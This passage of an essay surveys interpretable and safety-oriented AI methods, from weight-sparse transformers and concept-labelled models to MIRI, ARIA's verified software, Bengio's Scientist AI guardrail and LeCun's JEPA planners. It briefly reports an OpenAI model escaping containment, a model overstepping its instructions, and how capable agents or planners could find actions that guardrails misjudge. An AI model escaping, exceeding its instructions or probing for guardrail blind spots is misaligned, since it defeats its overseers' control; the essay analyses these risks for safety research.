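But the columns in these tables have meanings because people chose what to record. For a photograph, the columns would hold the brightness of each pixel, and no short rule about individual pixels will identify a cat. The network has to learn which quantities are useful, and that step makes it opaque.

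Even tables become unreadable with enough columns. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) explains that when columns are closely related, a simple weighted sum can give a negative weight to something that ought to count in a person's favour. Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's income, a and b, that nearly always agree. The formulas a and 5a − 4b then give almost the same predictions, but the second appears to penalise higher income. With thousands of such columns, it isn't clear that the sum is any easier to interpret than a neural network. Wentworth's warning also applies to Rudin's rules, where "prior offences" means offences that the authorities recorded, which depends partly on where the police were looking.

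### Networks with most of their weights removed

Another approach keeps the network but removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many others.

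The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 parts and 9 connections. In it, an early layer produces one signal for the presence of an opening mark and another for its type, and a later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

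Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict where the model would fail. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They found this fault by reading the system, which Boiten says developers of neural networks can't do.

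Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, which is tolerable. The main obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which would cost roughly $40 million to $440 million at $2 an hour for each H100. If the ratio stayed the same, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would cost $14 billion to $140 billion. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3 but don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They already find it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

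It is also unclear how much of a sparse model people can understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The table shows how often a rule was reliable.

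| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4 |

Sparsity clearly helps, and the rules were most often reliable for the weights with the largest effects. The measured share of weights with reliable rules is probably too low, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings. Still, about 85 percent of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not yet explain what the weight does.

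Small circuits can also be misleading, because they can be readable explanations of something the model isn't doing. Jacob Drori, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also tried the same search on a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had never learned to do it. In another test, Drori looked for the circuit that chooses "him" or "her" in sentences about two people, using only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people were of the same sex, while the full model was right about 81 percent of the time. Drori blames the search and not sparse training, so a better search might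 fix the problem, though the circuits might be larger.

Training an ordinary network and removing weights afterwards takes less computation than sparse training. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from networks that label photographs. The remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, but the circuits behind the networks' decisions included slightly more parts than before. Zhang removed a much smaller share of the weights than OpenAI did, and from a different kind of network, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that removing weights after training doesn't give developers the simpler circuits that sparse training does.

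### A language model with labelled concepts

Readability may come at a far lower price if developers ask for less of it. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion weights, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls the first inherently interpretable language model. Most of it is an ordinary transformer. For each token the transformer produces a list of numbers, h, which other models would convert directly into a score for every possible output token. Steerling first splits it into three:

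h = k + u + ε

Here k combines more than 33,000 labelled concepts, u combines many more unlabelled concepts that the model finds itself, and ε is the remainder. The score for token y is k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y, where W_y is the list of weights for that token. A user can see exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer made performance slightly worse, and that this penalty didn't grow with scale. Larger models were also better at recognising the labelled concepts. Steerling's average score on standard tests was within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the company's own results, and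 a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 1,500 times as much computing power as Steerling's did. But if the trend holds, interpretable models don't have to be much weaker than other models.

The explanation users get is also limited. The three parts always add up to h because ε is defined as the remainder, so an exact sum doesn't prove that the concepts are the right ones. Training discourages the model from relying on the remainder by randomly leaving it out. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output comes through concepts, but they include unlabelled concepts, so the figure can be high even if people can't interpret much of what it counts. Above all, the concept layer contains only about 4 percent of the weights and comes after the transformer. A user might see that the concept "medical advice" made a word more likely, but not how the transformer's computation led to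 that concept.

In *simulus shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter simulus raises a more basic worry, that training concepts to match their labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. Madsen and colleagues have a partial answer, since users can change the output by strengthening or suppressing a concept. But subtracting the concept of academic publishing also made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, until the developers restricted the subtraction to words that the concept favoured. Steerling can also list training passages related to an answer, but it finds them by similarity, which doesn't show that they influenced the answer.

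### How much transparency could a change of method buy?

*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* describes a dilemma in making deep learning readable. Weak pressure toward readability leaves the system nearly as messy as before, while strong pressure makes it far less capable. Steerling fits the first case fairly well, and OpenAI's sparse models fit the second. Nobody has yet found a useful setting in between or ruled one out.

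The dilemma doesn't arise for decisions that depend on a few well-chosen quantities, such as many decisions about loans, bail or medical risk. For these, changing the method can make the whole model readable, often with little loss of accuracy. Where people already understand a subject well, as with the optics of an animated film, they can write a readable simulator, though it may take years. The third premise of the argument from opacity is true for both kinds of task. It is so far unsupported for open-ended work with language and images, because no known method produces a readable system with anything like the abilities of the best language models of 2026.

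Partial transparency could still be useful in those systems, because some parts matter much more than others. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one only on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than imitating all of it. In an early test, they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model it was imitating, which made that model much more likely to close the text with the wrong mark. This is a way to study a scaled network, not to replace one. But a replacement would not have to be fully readable either. People could accept not understanding a system's knowledge of tyres and weddings if they could reliably read its goals.

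## What happened to the methods designed for safety?

A few research groups have tried to build AI using methods they chose because people would be able to control the result. Their record is the most direct evidence on whether researchers could make such methods capable enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the most radical attempt. In 2017, it began looking for a way to build AI without the procedure that trains neural networks. Two larger programmes came later, at the British research agency ARIA and at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero. Both rely on neural networks and try to limit the harm those networks can do.

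### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a deep learning model's weights, with "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization, designed for transparency and alignability" (MIRI, 2018). Optimisation, of which gradient descent is one kind, means searching through possibilities for one that scores well. The new foundations didn't have to match deep learning for speed or convenience, but they had to apply as widely. A related project looked for parts of thinking that people could fully understand, without going back to symbolic AI. MIRI's leaders believed that a system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust.

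MIRI's staff tested their intuitions by writing experimental software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. They judged a result by whether it left them less confused about ideas such as optimisation, and cared little about what the software could do. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, warned that the new algorithms would not sort pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI also kept the technical details private, partly because it worried that a better understanding of optimisation would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

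In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the work to end soon. Two years later MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because of how the team carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had also come to think that they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built advanced AI another way. Some staff left, some turned to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the project. Soares and Yudkowsky now argue for halting the development of superhuman AI.

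The failure is weak evidence that no transparent foundation exists, because the effort was small. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Four years at that rate would total about $30 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of renting the chips for one training run of 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose a reader in 2017 thought there was a 20 percent chance that researchers could build general AI on a transparent foundation. Suppose also that, if this was possible, a team of this size had a 10 percent chance of making clear progress within four years. The team's failure would then lower the reader's estimate only to 18 percent. Someone who shared the team's early optimism might have put its chance at 50 percent, in which case the estimate would fall to 11 percent.

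MIRI's secrecy makes the evidence even harder to use. Outsiders can't tell which ideas it tried, so they can't check whether the theory was wrong or fix a mistake in how the team applied it, and another group could spend years repeating the same failure. The episode still counts against the prediction that methods of this kind will win, because the people with perhaps the strongest motive to replace gradient descent gave up, and the better-funded programmes that followed didn't continue the search.

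Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed a compromise in 2023 called *cognitive emulation*. Its engineers would build systems that reason in humanlike steps, each small enough for a person to follow, and would use language models only for steps that nobody knew how to program. People could then read what passed from one step to the next and predict the system's limits. This works only if the steps stay small, because engineers who hand a whole task to the language model to save effort again rely on an opaque system.

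### A guarantee for a water tank

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Bengio and others propose proving facts about how an AI system behaves, whether or not anyone can understand its internal workings. A *guaranteed safe* system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the chance that it will break a safety rule. The guarantee requires a world model and a specification of what must never happen. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

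For example, imagine a neural network that controls the inlet valve of a water tank. The tank overflows above 100 litres, and the pump it feeds breaks if the level drops below 10. Each minute the network either opens the valve, which adds 10 litres, or keeps it closed. If h is the level now, the world model gives the level a minute later as

h′ = h + u − d

where u is 0 or 10, depending on the valve, and d is the water that customers use, which can be anything from 0 to 6 litres. The specification is that h must always stay between 10 and 100.

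The network may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it, so the engineers put a few lines of ordinary code between it and the valve. This code closes the valve whenever the level is above 90, opens it whenever the level is below 16, and otherwise lets the network decide. The verifier has three cases to check:

- Above 90 litres, the valve is closed. The level can't rise, and it falls by at most 6, so it ends between 84 and 100.
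- Below 16 litres, the valve is open. The tank gains 10 litres and loses at most 6, so a level of at least 10 ends between 14 and 26.
- From 16 to 90 litres, the network may do as it likes. The level falls by at most 6 and rises by at most 10, so it ends between 10 and 100.

A tank that starts within the limits therefore never leaves them. Unlike testing alone, the proof covers any network, however badly trained, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining.

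It doesn't hold for every tank, however. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 9 litres a minute, a level of 16 with the valve closed drops to 7, and the pump breaks although the proof contains no error. The engineers could widen the range for d, but if they allow for losses of up to 15 litres a minute, no controller can pass, because the inlet supplies only 10. A useful world model has to be broad enough to be true, but not so broad that no controller can satisfy the verifier.

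Stating the guarantee in probabilities makes it more realistic, but it is still demanding. Suppose the engineers can show that the chance of losing more than 6 litres in any given minute is at most one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so they can guarantee only that the chance of leaving the model's range during a year is below 53 percent. To lower that to one in 1,000, they would need a limit of about two in a billion per minute. By the 3/n rule, records alone could support such a limit only after 3,000 years without an exception, so the engineers would need some other reason to believe it, such as the width of the pipe.

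### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson objected to such plans in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". A proof concerns symbols, and somebody still has to show that the symbols match the world. An engineer can do that for a tank with a few measurements. But many of the AI dangers people fear most involve biology or human behaviour, and nobody has equations that predict what an unfamiliar molecule will do in a human body. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. People also have to keep inspecting the equipment, since a proof about one valve no longer applies once somebody replaces it.

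*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a partial answer, which is that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification and can overestimate the danger wherever the truth is uncertain. For example, the owners of a machine that makes DNA to order don't need to predict what every possible sequence would do to a patient if the specification allows only sequences on an approved list. Software can enforce that rule, and a verifier can check the software.

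The drawback is that the machine can't make anything new, which would defeat the purpose in a laboratory that designs drugs. Dickson's objection therefore doesn't rule out guarantees where people trust their equations or can list what is permitted. It is much stronger against a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant, whose users want it to do things that nobody has listed.

### ARIA's change of course

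The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, put £59 million into testing these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. One part of the programme was to produce a toolkit for mathematical assurance, intended for machines controlled by software. Another was to pay for a dedicated team to develop specialised AI that could use the toolkit.

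ARIA cancelled the search for that team in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded his forecasts. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive "by default" in commercial models. He had already concluded that he would more likely than not reject every applicant.

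This resembles what happened to the experts in speech and vision, except that here the specialised system lost out to general models before anyone had built it. ARIA cited the success of scaling as its reason, so the decision isn't evidence that the guarantees had failed. It does show how hard it is to justify developing a separate kind of AI for safety when general models improve so fast.

The programme instead worked on a broader toolkit for verifying software and hardware, auditing systems of many AI agents, and handling less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections across the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, and AI is giving more people the skill to attack them.

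Dalrymple gave two reasons for favouring this kind of work. In information technology, researchers find out faster whether an idea works, which matters if AI is about to change society. People will also need good ways to oversee AI that carries out long research projects by itself. He didn't mention Dickson's objection, but the new direction avoids much of it because the world model for a program consists largely of the rules of its programming language, which people wrote.

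### Software that carries a proof

ARIA's new plan is to have neural networks write programs that people can trust without trusting the networks. A person writes a specification in a formal language. An AI agent then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A small, trusted checker verifies each step of the proof and rejects the program if any step fails. The agent can be as opaque as any other language model, because the case for trusting the program doesn't depend on the agent having good intentions.

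A specification for a firewall might require that no message reaches a pump's controls without a valid signature. There are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible messages of just 64 bytes, so testers could try only a negligible share of them. A proof that the program meets the specification covers them all. The proof also remains valid if the developer retrains the agent that wrote the program, because it doesn't refer to the agent.

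Verified software existed long before language models, and a DARPA programme showed about a decade ago that it can be meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple announced the change. But verified software was extremely slow to produce. The designers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years to prove 8,700 lines of code correct, or roughly two lines per working day.

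AI could remove most of that labour. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, length alone no longer seems to be a serious obstacle. But mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, whereas each program needs a new specification, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

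Such omissions are much harder to spot in a specification for a web browser. An agent that wrote both the specification and the program could make its job easier by leaving out an awkward requirement, so people would still need to read the specification closely. Some attacks also exploit things that specifications usually don't cover. Attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how long a program took to run, even when all its answers were correct.

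ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their models with it. A proof checker gives better feedback in reinforcement learning than ordinary tests, because a program can pass a set of tests and still fail in other cases, while a proof has to cover every case. Models that get better at proofs would then make the toolkit more useful. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win". A programme designed for safety will therefore also help make scaled models more capable, and a model that is better at reasoning about software may be better at finding weaknesses to attack.

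Verified software could still make scaled models easier to contain. A verified barrier would have stopped the OpenAI model that got out in September 2026, if the barrier's specification had covered the route the model took. It would not have made the model any easier to understand. Most of the work people want from AI, such as giving medical advice or running a project, has no formal specification to check it against.

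### A predictor without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most ambitious of the current attempts because it would change what a neural network learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that today's training can give a model goals that nobody chose. Pre-training teaches it to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way. Post-training then rewards it for answers that win approval, which can teach it to flatter or deceive.

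Scientist AI is supposed to learn only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its central network, the Predictor, takes a question y and some background information x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule. If W is a hypothesis about how the world works and D is the training data, then

P(W | D) ∝ P(D | W) × P(W)

P(W) is the hypothesis's probability before anyone sees the data, and is higher for simpler hypotheses. P(D | W) measures how well the hypothesis explains the data. The ideal predictor would weight all hypotheses this way and average their answers. No computer could do that, so the network learns to approximate the average.

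Before training, a program would label each item in the training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a claim that somebody made at a certain time and place. Most text would count as claims. The network then has to explain why people made those claims, and it must always consider the possible explanation that a claim is true.

For example, suppose the Predictor initially gives a new drug a 50 percent chance of working, and the manufacturer then announces that it works. If manufacturers make such announcements about 95 percent of drugs that work and 80 percent of those that don't, the probability rises only to 54 percent. If an independent trial then reports success, as such trials do for 80 percent of drugs that work and 5 percent of those that don't, the probability rises to 95 percent. A language model that learned to imitate the announcement and the trial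 report would mainly learn that people write that the drug works.

This assumes that the truth usually explains what people say more simply than the alternatives do. That may not hold where many people repeat the same mistake and there are few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption that experiments will have to test.

The other main rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property they call *consequence-invariance*. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts of bank failures came true could learn to announce that a healthy bank is about to fail, because frightened customers would withdraw their money and make the forecast correct. Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. It could predict that its announcement would cause a panic, but nothing in its training would favour causing one. Developers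 could add the outcomes of its forecasts to the training data for a later model, but they couldn't use them to choose between versions of the current model.

For harder questions, a second learned component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several lines of reasoning. A user can read the statements, but the networks that generate and evaluate them remain opaque. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that never appear in the statements, but they argue that a hidden goal could do serious damage only through a long pattern of wrong answers.

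Ordinary code around the Predictor releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer, then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

### What the safety theorem proves

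This check is no use if the Predictor underestimates harm on purpose. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount even with the check in place. The theorem is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors fall into bands by the size of their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when Predictors are drawn from the random settings a network has before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

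The proof is short. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all the bands, of the chance of landing in a band times the share of Predictors in that band that are dangerous. That share is never more than C × R, and the chances of landing in the bands add up to 1, so the total is at most C × R. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in showing that C and R are small, which the theorem doesn't do.

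Bengio and colleagues argue informally that R is small. They imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one Predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

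But a neural network's mistakes are rarely independent, because it applies what it has learned to many cases at once. A Predictor that had learned the general belief that flattery is harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes because of it. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some band held that belief, R would be at least 0.001. Training should weaken the belief if the data contradict it, but the theorem doesn't account for that because its bound uses the worst band. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors may not be as rare as their argument requires if they coincide with common kinds of error.

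They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. That removes an important source of danger, but dangerous Predictors could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training favours. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

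A simpler argument doesn't need C or R. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal Bayesian answers, so it would be safe if a system that gave those answers was safe. But even the ideal answers depend on the data, which may not reveal a danger. Many individually acceptable releases could also add up to an unacceptable risk. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the system.

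LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem gives some support to the narrower claim that the honesty which makes a Predictor accurate also makes hidden goals less likely. Safety may well cost more, since LawZero wants to train the Predictor from scratch on specially prepared data instead of starting from an existing language model.

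### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough to last about 18 months according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing system in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Nvidia has also donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI, according to LawZero (2026).

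This is far more than MIRI had, though it would cover little more than salaries and one training run of 10²⁶ operations at H100 rental prices. Scientist AI needs a lot of computing power because its main components are neural networks. If it succeeds, it will be a new way to train such networks and will depend on many of the same advances in chips as competing methods.

LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working Scientist AI, so the system's ability is almost entirely untested. *Safety from Honesty* lists requirements for the program that labels facts and claims, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. The experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page is about other developers' language models, which could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

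LawZero's first product will be a guardrail for existing AI agents. Before an agent such as Claude acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, an employee said LawZero will "maybe" end up with an entirely new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude. For now, LawZero, like ARIA, is making an addition to scaled models.

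A guardrail could help a lot without making the agent any easier to understand. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions and the guardrail misses 5 percent of such attempts, harm gets through once in 200,000 actions. But this assumes that the agent's harmful actions are no harder to spot than the ones in the guardrail's tests. A capable agent could look for actions that the guardrail misjudges, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

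### From predictions to actions

The most common objection to a predictor without goals is that somebody can easily give it one. Let G be any goal. A short program can list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely G is after each, and carry out the action a that maximises

Q(G | do(a))

where do(a) means that someone deliberately takes the action. A fraudster, for instance, could write 1,000 emails to a bank clerk and ask which is most likely to persuade her to transfer money. The Predictor could answer all 1,000 questions honestly and still help to commit the fraud. Its guardrail might refuse, but only if the designers had included fraud among the harms it checks for and it recognised the purpose of the questions.

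Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor inside an agent. They would put the agent's goals in ordinary code, where auditors can read them, instead of leaving them hidden in the weights. That would be an improvement on a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose developers couldn't simply look up why it overstepped its instructions. It would achieve much of what a more transparent method is supposed to, even though the Predictor itself would still be opaque.

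A goal that people can read may still lead to actions they don't want. If the goal in the code is to find the action most likely to cut a factory's costs by 20 percent, the result may be to switch off the safety equipment. The designers can set the guardrail to block that, but only if they think of it first or describe harm in general terms that cover it. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

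The objection matters for LawZero's own plans as well as for misuse. Customers want AI that can run experiments, write software and complete long tasks, and LawZero is already working on versions of Scientist AI that can act. LawZero's safety theorem applies to the Predictor inside such a system, so LawZero would need a new argument that the whole agent is safe.

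## Would the methods designed for greater ability be easier to control?

Most of the money for alternatives to language models goes to companies that chose their methods to make AI more capable. According to Transformer, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs have each raised about $1 billion in 2026, several times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. Their founders want to overcome weaknesses they see in language models, such as poor planning and reliance on human data. If one of these companies succeeds, developers may adopt its method whether or not it makes AI easier to control.

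### Predicting a summary of the world

Companies use the term "world model" for very different products. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates video of an imaginary place that an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. Yann LeCun thinks a world model shouldn't generate video. Nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be in the next frame, and a network that has to predict every pixel tends to produce a blur.

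LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network, E, turns video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor network, P, sees the summary of one part of a video and predicts the summary of another part. Training reduces

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖₁

where x is the part the system sees, y is the part it has to predict, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The encoder can leave out the leaves, since leaving out what nobody can predict makes the predictor's job easier. It could also leave out everything. If it gave the same list for every video, the predictions would always be perfect and useless. Designers have several ways to prevent this "collapse", such as computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

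In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned how each movement changes the encoder's summary of the video.

A person gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the desired result. The system samples 800 possible actions, predicts the summary each would lead to, and keeps the actions whose predicted summaries are closest to the picture's. It then samples 800 more actions near the best ones, and does this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, looks again and makes a new plan. Planning each action takes 16 seconds. When the team tried the same approach with Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning each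 action took four minutes with a tenth as many samples, and the robot never managed to pick up an object and put it in place.

The table compares V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Each figure is an average across two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo (%) | V-JEPA 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
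| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the system. They tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied pictures of two intermediate steps, so they did part of the planning themselves.

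Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, dropped the intermediate pictures and enlarged the predictor to 8 billion weights. Their robot grasped objects in 67 percent of attempts and lifted them in 50 percent, but completed the pick-and-place task in only 27 percent. A model that follows written instructions completed that task in 53 percent of attempts but failed every lift. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

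Longer plans are harder still. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three world models on steering a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. When the models were used to plan individual movements, the robot could reach goals one cell away, but succeeded at most 1 percent of the time at two cells. Planning with learned "skills", which bundle several movements, raised success at one cell to between 71 and 90 percent, but success at four cells was only 3 to 11 percent.

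World models also benefit from scaling. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fell predictably as computing power increased, and that no model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10²² operations. Their largest training run used about a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, so much larger runs are possible. However, the fitted curve suggests that more computing power alone will soon bring little improvement with the present data and training. If JEPA replaces language models, its networks will probably be very large too, and there is no reason to expect their weights to be easier to read.

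LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to build such systems at AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result of its own at the time. In September, TechCrunch reported that AMI Labs and its rivals were keeping their progress secret, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The best public evidence about JEPA therefore comes from Meta and other researchers.

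### Goals and guardrails

LeCun says his systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", in the words of LeCun (2024). A language model acting as an agent produces its next action directly. LeCun's agent would search for a sequence of actions with a low total cost:

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the states that the world model predicts after each action. T measures how far the last state is from the goal, and G is a "guardrail" that adds a penalty for any dangerous state on the way.

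A robot carrying a hot pan could cross a kitchen by a direct route, which takes four seconds but passes close to a child, or by a detour, which takes seven. If T also counts the seconds and G adds 100 for coming within half a metre of a person, the direct route totals 104 and the detour totals 7, so the robot takes the detour, which has the lower total. To make the robot more cautious, its operators could increase the distance from half a metre to a metre without retraining anything.

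That would be an improvement on language models. Training GPT-6.1 Astra to persist apparently weakened its restraint, whereas persistence and restraint could be separate terms in LeCun's design. LeCun goes further in Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, and says that predicting the consequences of actions is the only way to build a reliable agent.

But the guardrail has to work on the world model's predictions. V-JEPA 2 represents a frame as about 360,000 numbers (16 × 16 × 1,408), none of them labelled "child". To find the child, engineers would have to train a detector, like the probes researchers use on language models. If the encoder leaves the child out, or the predictor puts her a metre from where she will be, the direct route scores 4 and the robot takes it. The robot's goal is hardly more readable. People can see the picture they supplied, but the robot minimises the distance between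 two long lists of numbers, and nobody knows exactly which features of the picture those numbers preserve.

People can also view the predictions as video, using a separate network that Zholus and colleagues trained to convert them. Larger models usually show objects and contacts more accurately in these videos. The videos could help an engineer see why a plan failed. But the video network has to make up three of every four frames, so a reassuring video may include details that the world model never predicted.

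Planning over longer periods could make the plans harder to read. LeCun's lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), give the example of someone travelling from an office in New York to Paris, who first plans to reach the airport, then to take a taxi, then to go down to the street. Each step has an English label on the slide. *H-JEPA* (2026) also plans at several levels, but its subgoals are predicted summaries, which are lists of numbers. The skills in *Skill-JEPA* are also learned codes. An operator would need another tool to tell whether a code meant "go to the airport".

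A guardrail is also more likely to fail when a planner searches for a good plan than in ordinary use. Suppose one in 10,000 possible actions is dangerous but the detector classifies it as safe. An agent that chose at random among the actions classified as safe would seldom pick a dangerous one. A planner that compared 8,000 independent candidates, about as many as V-JEPA 2 considers before each movement, would have a 55 percent chance of considering at least one. If that action were also the quickest way to the goal, the planner would choose it.

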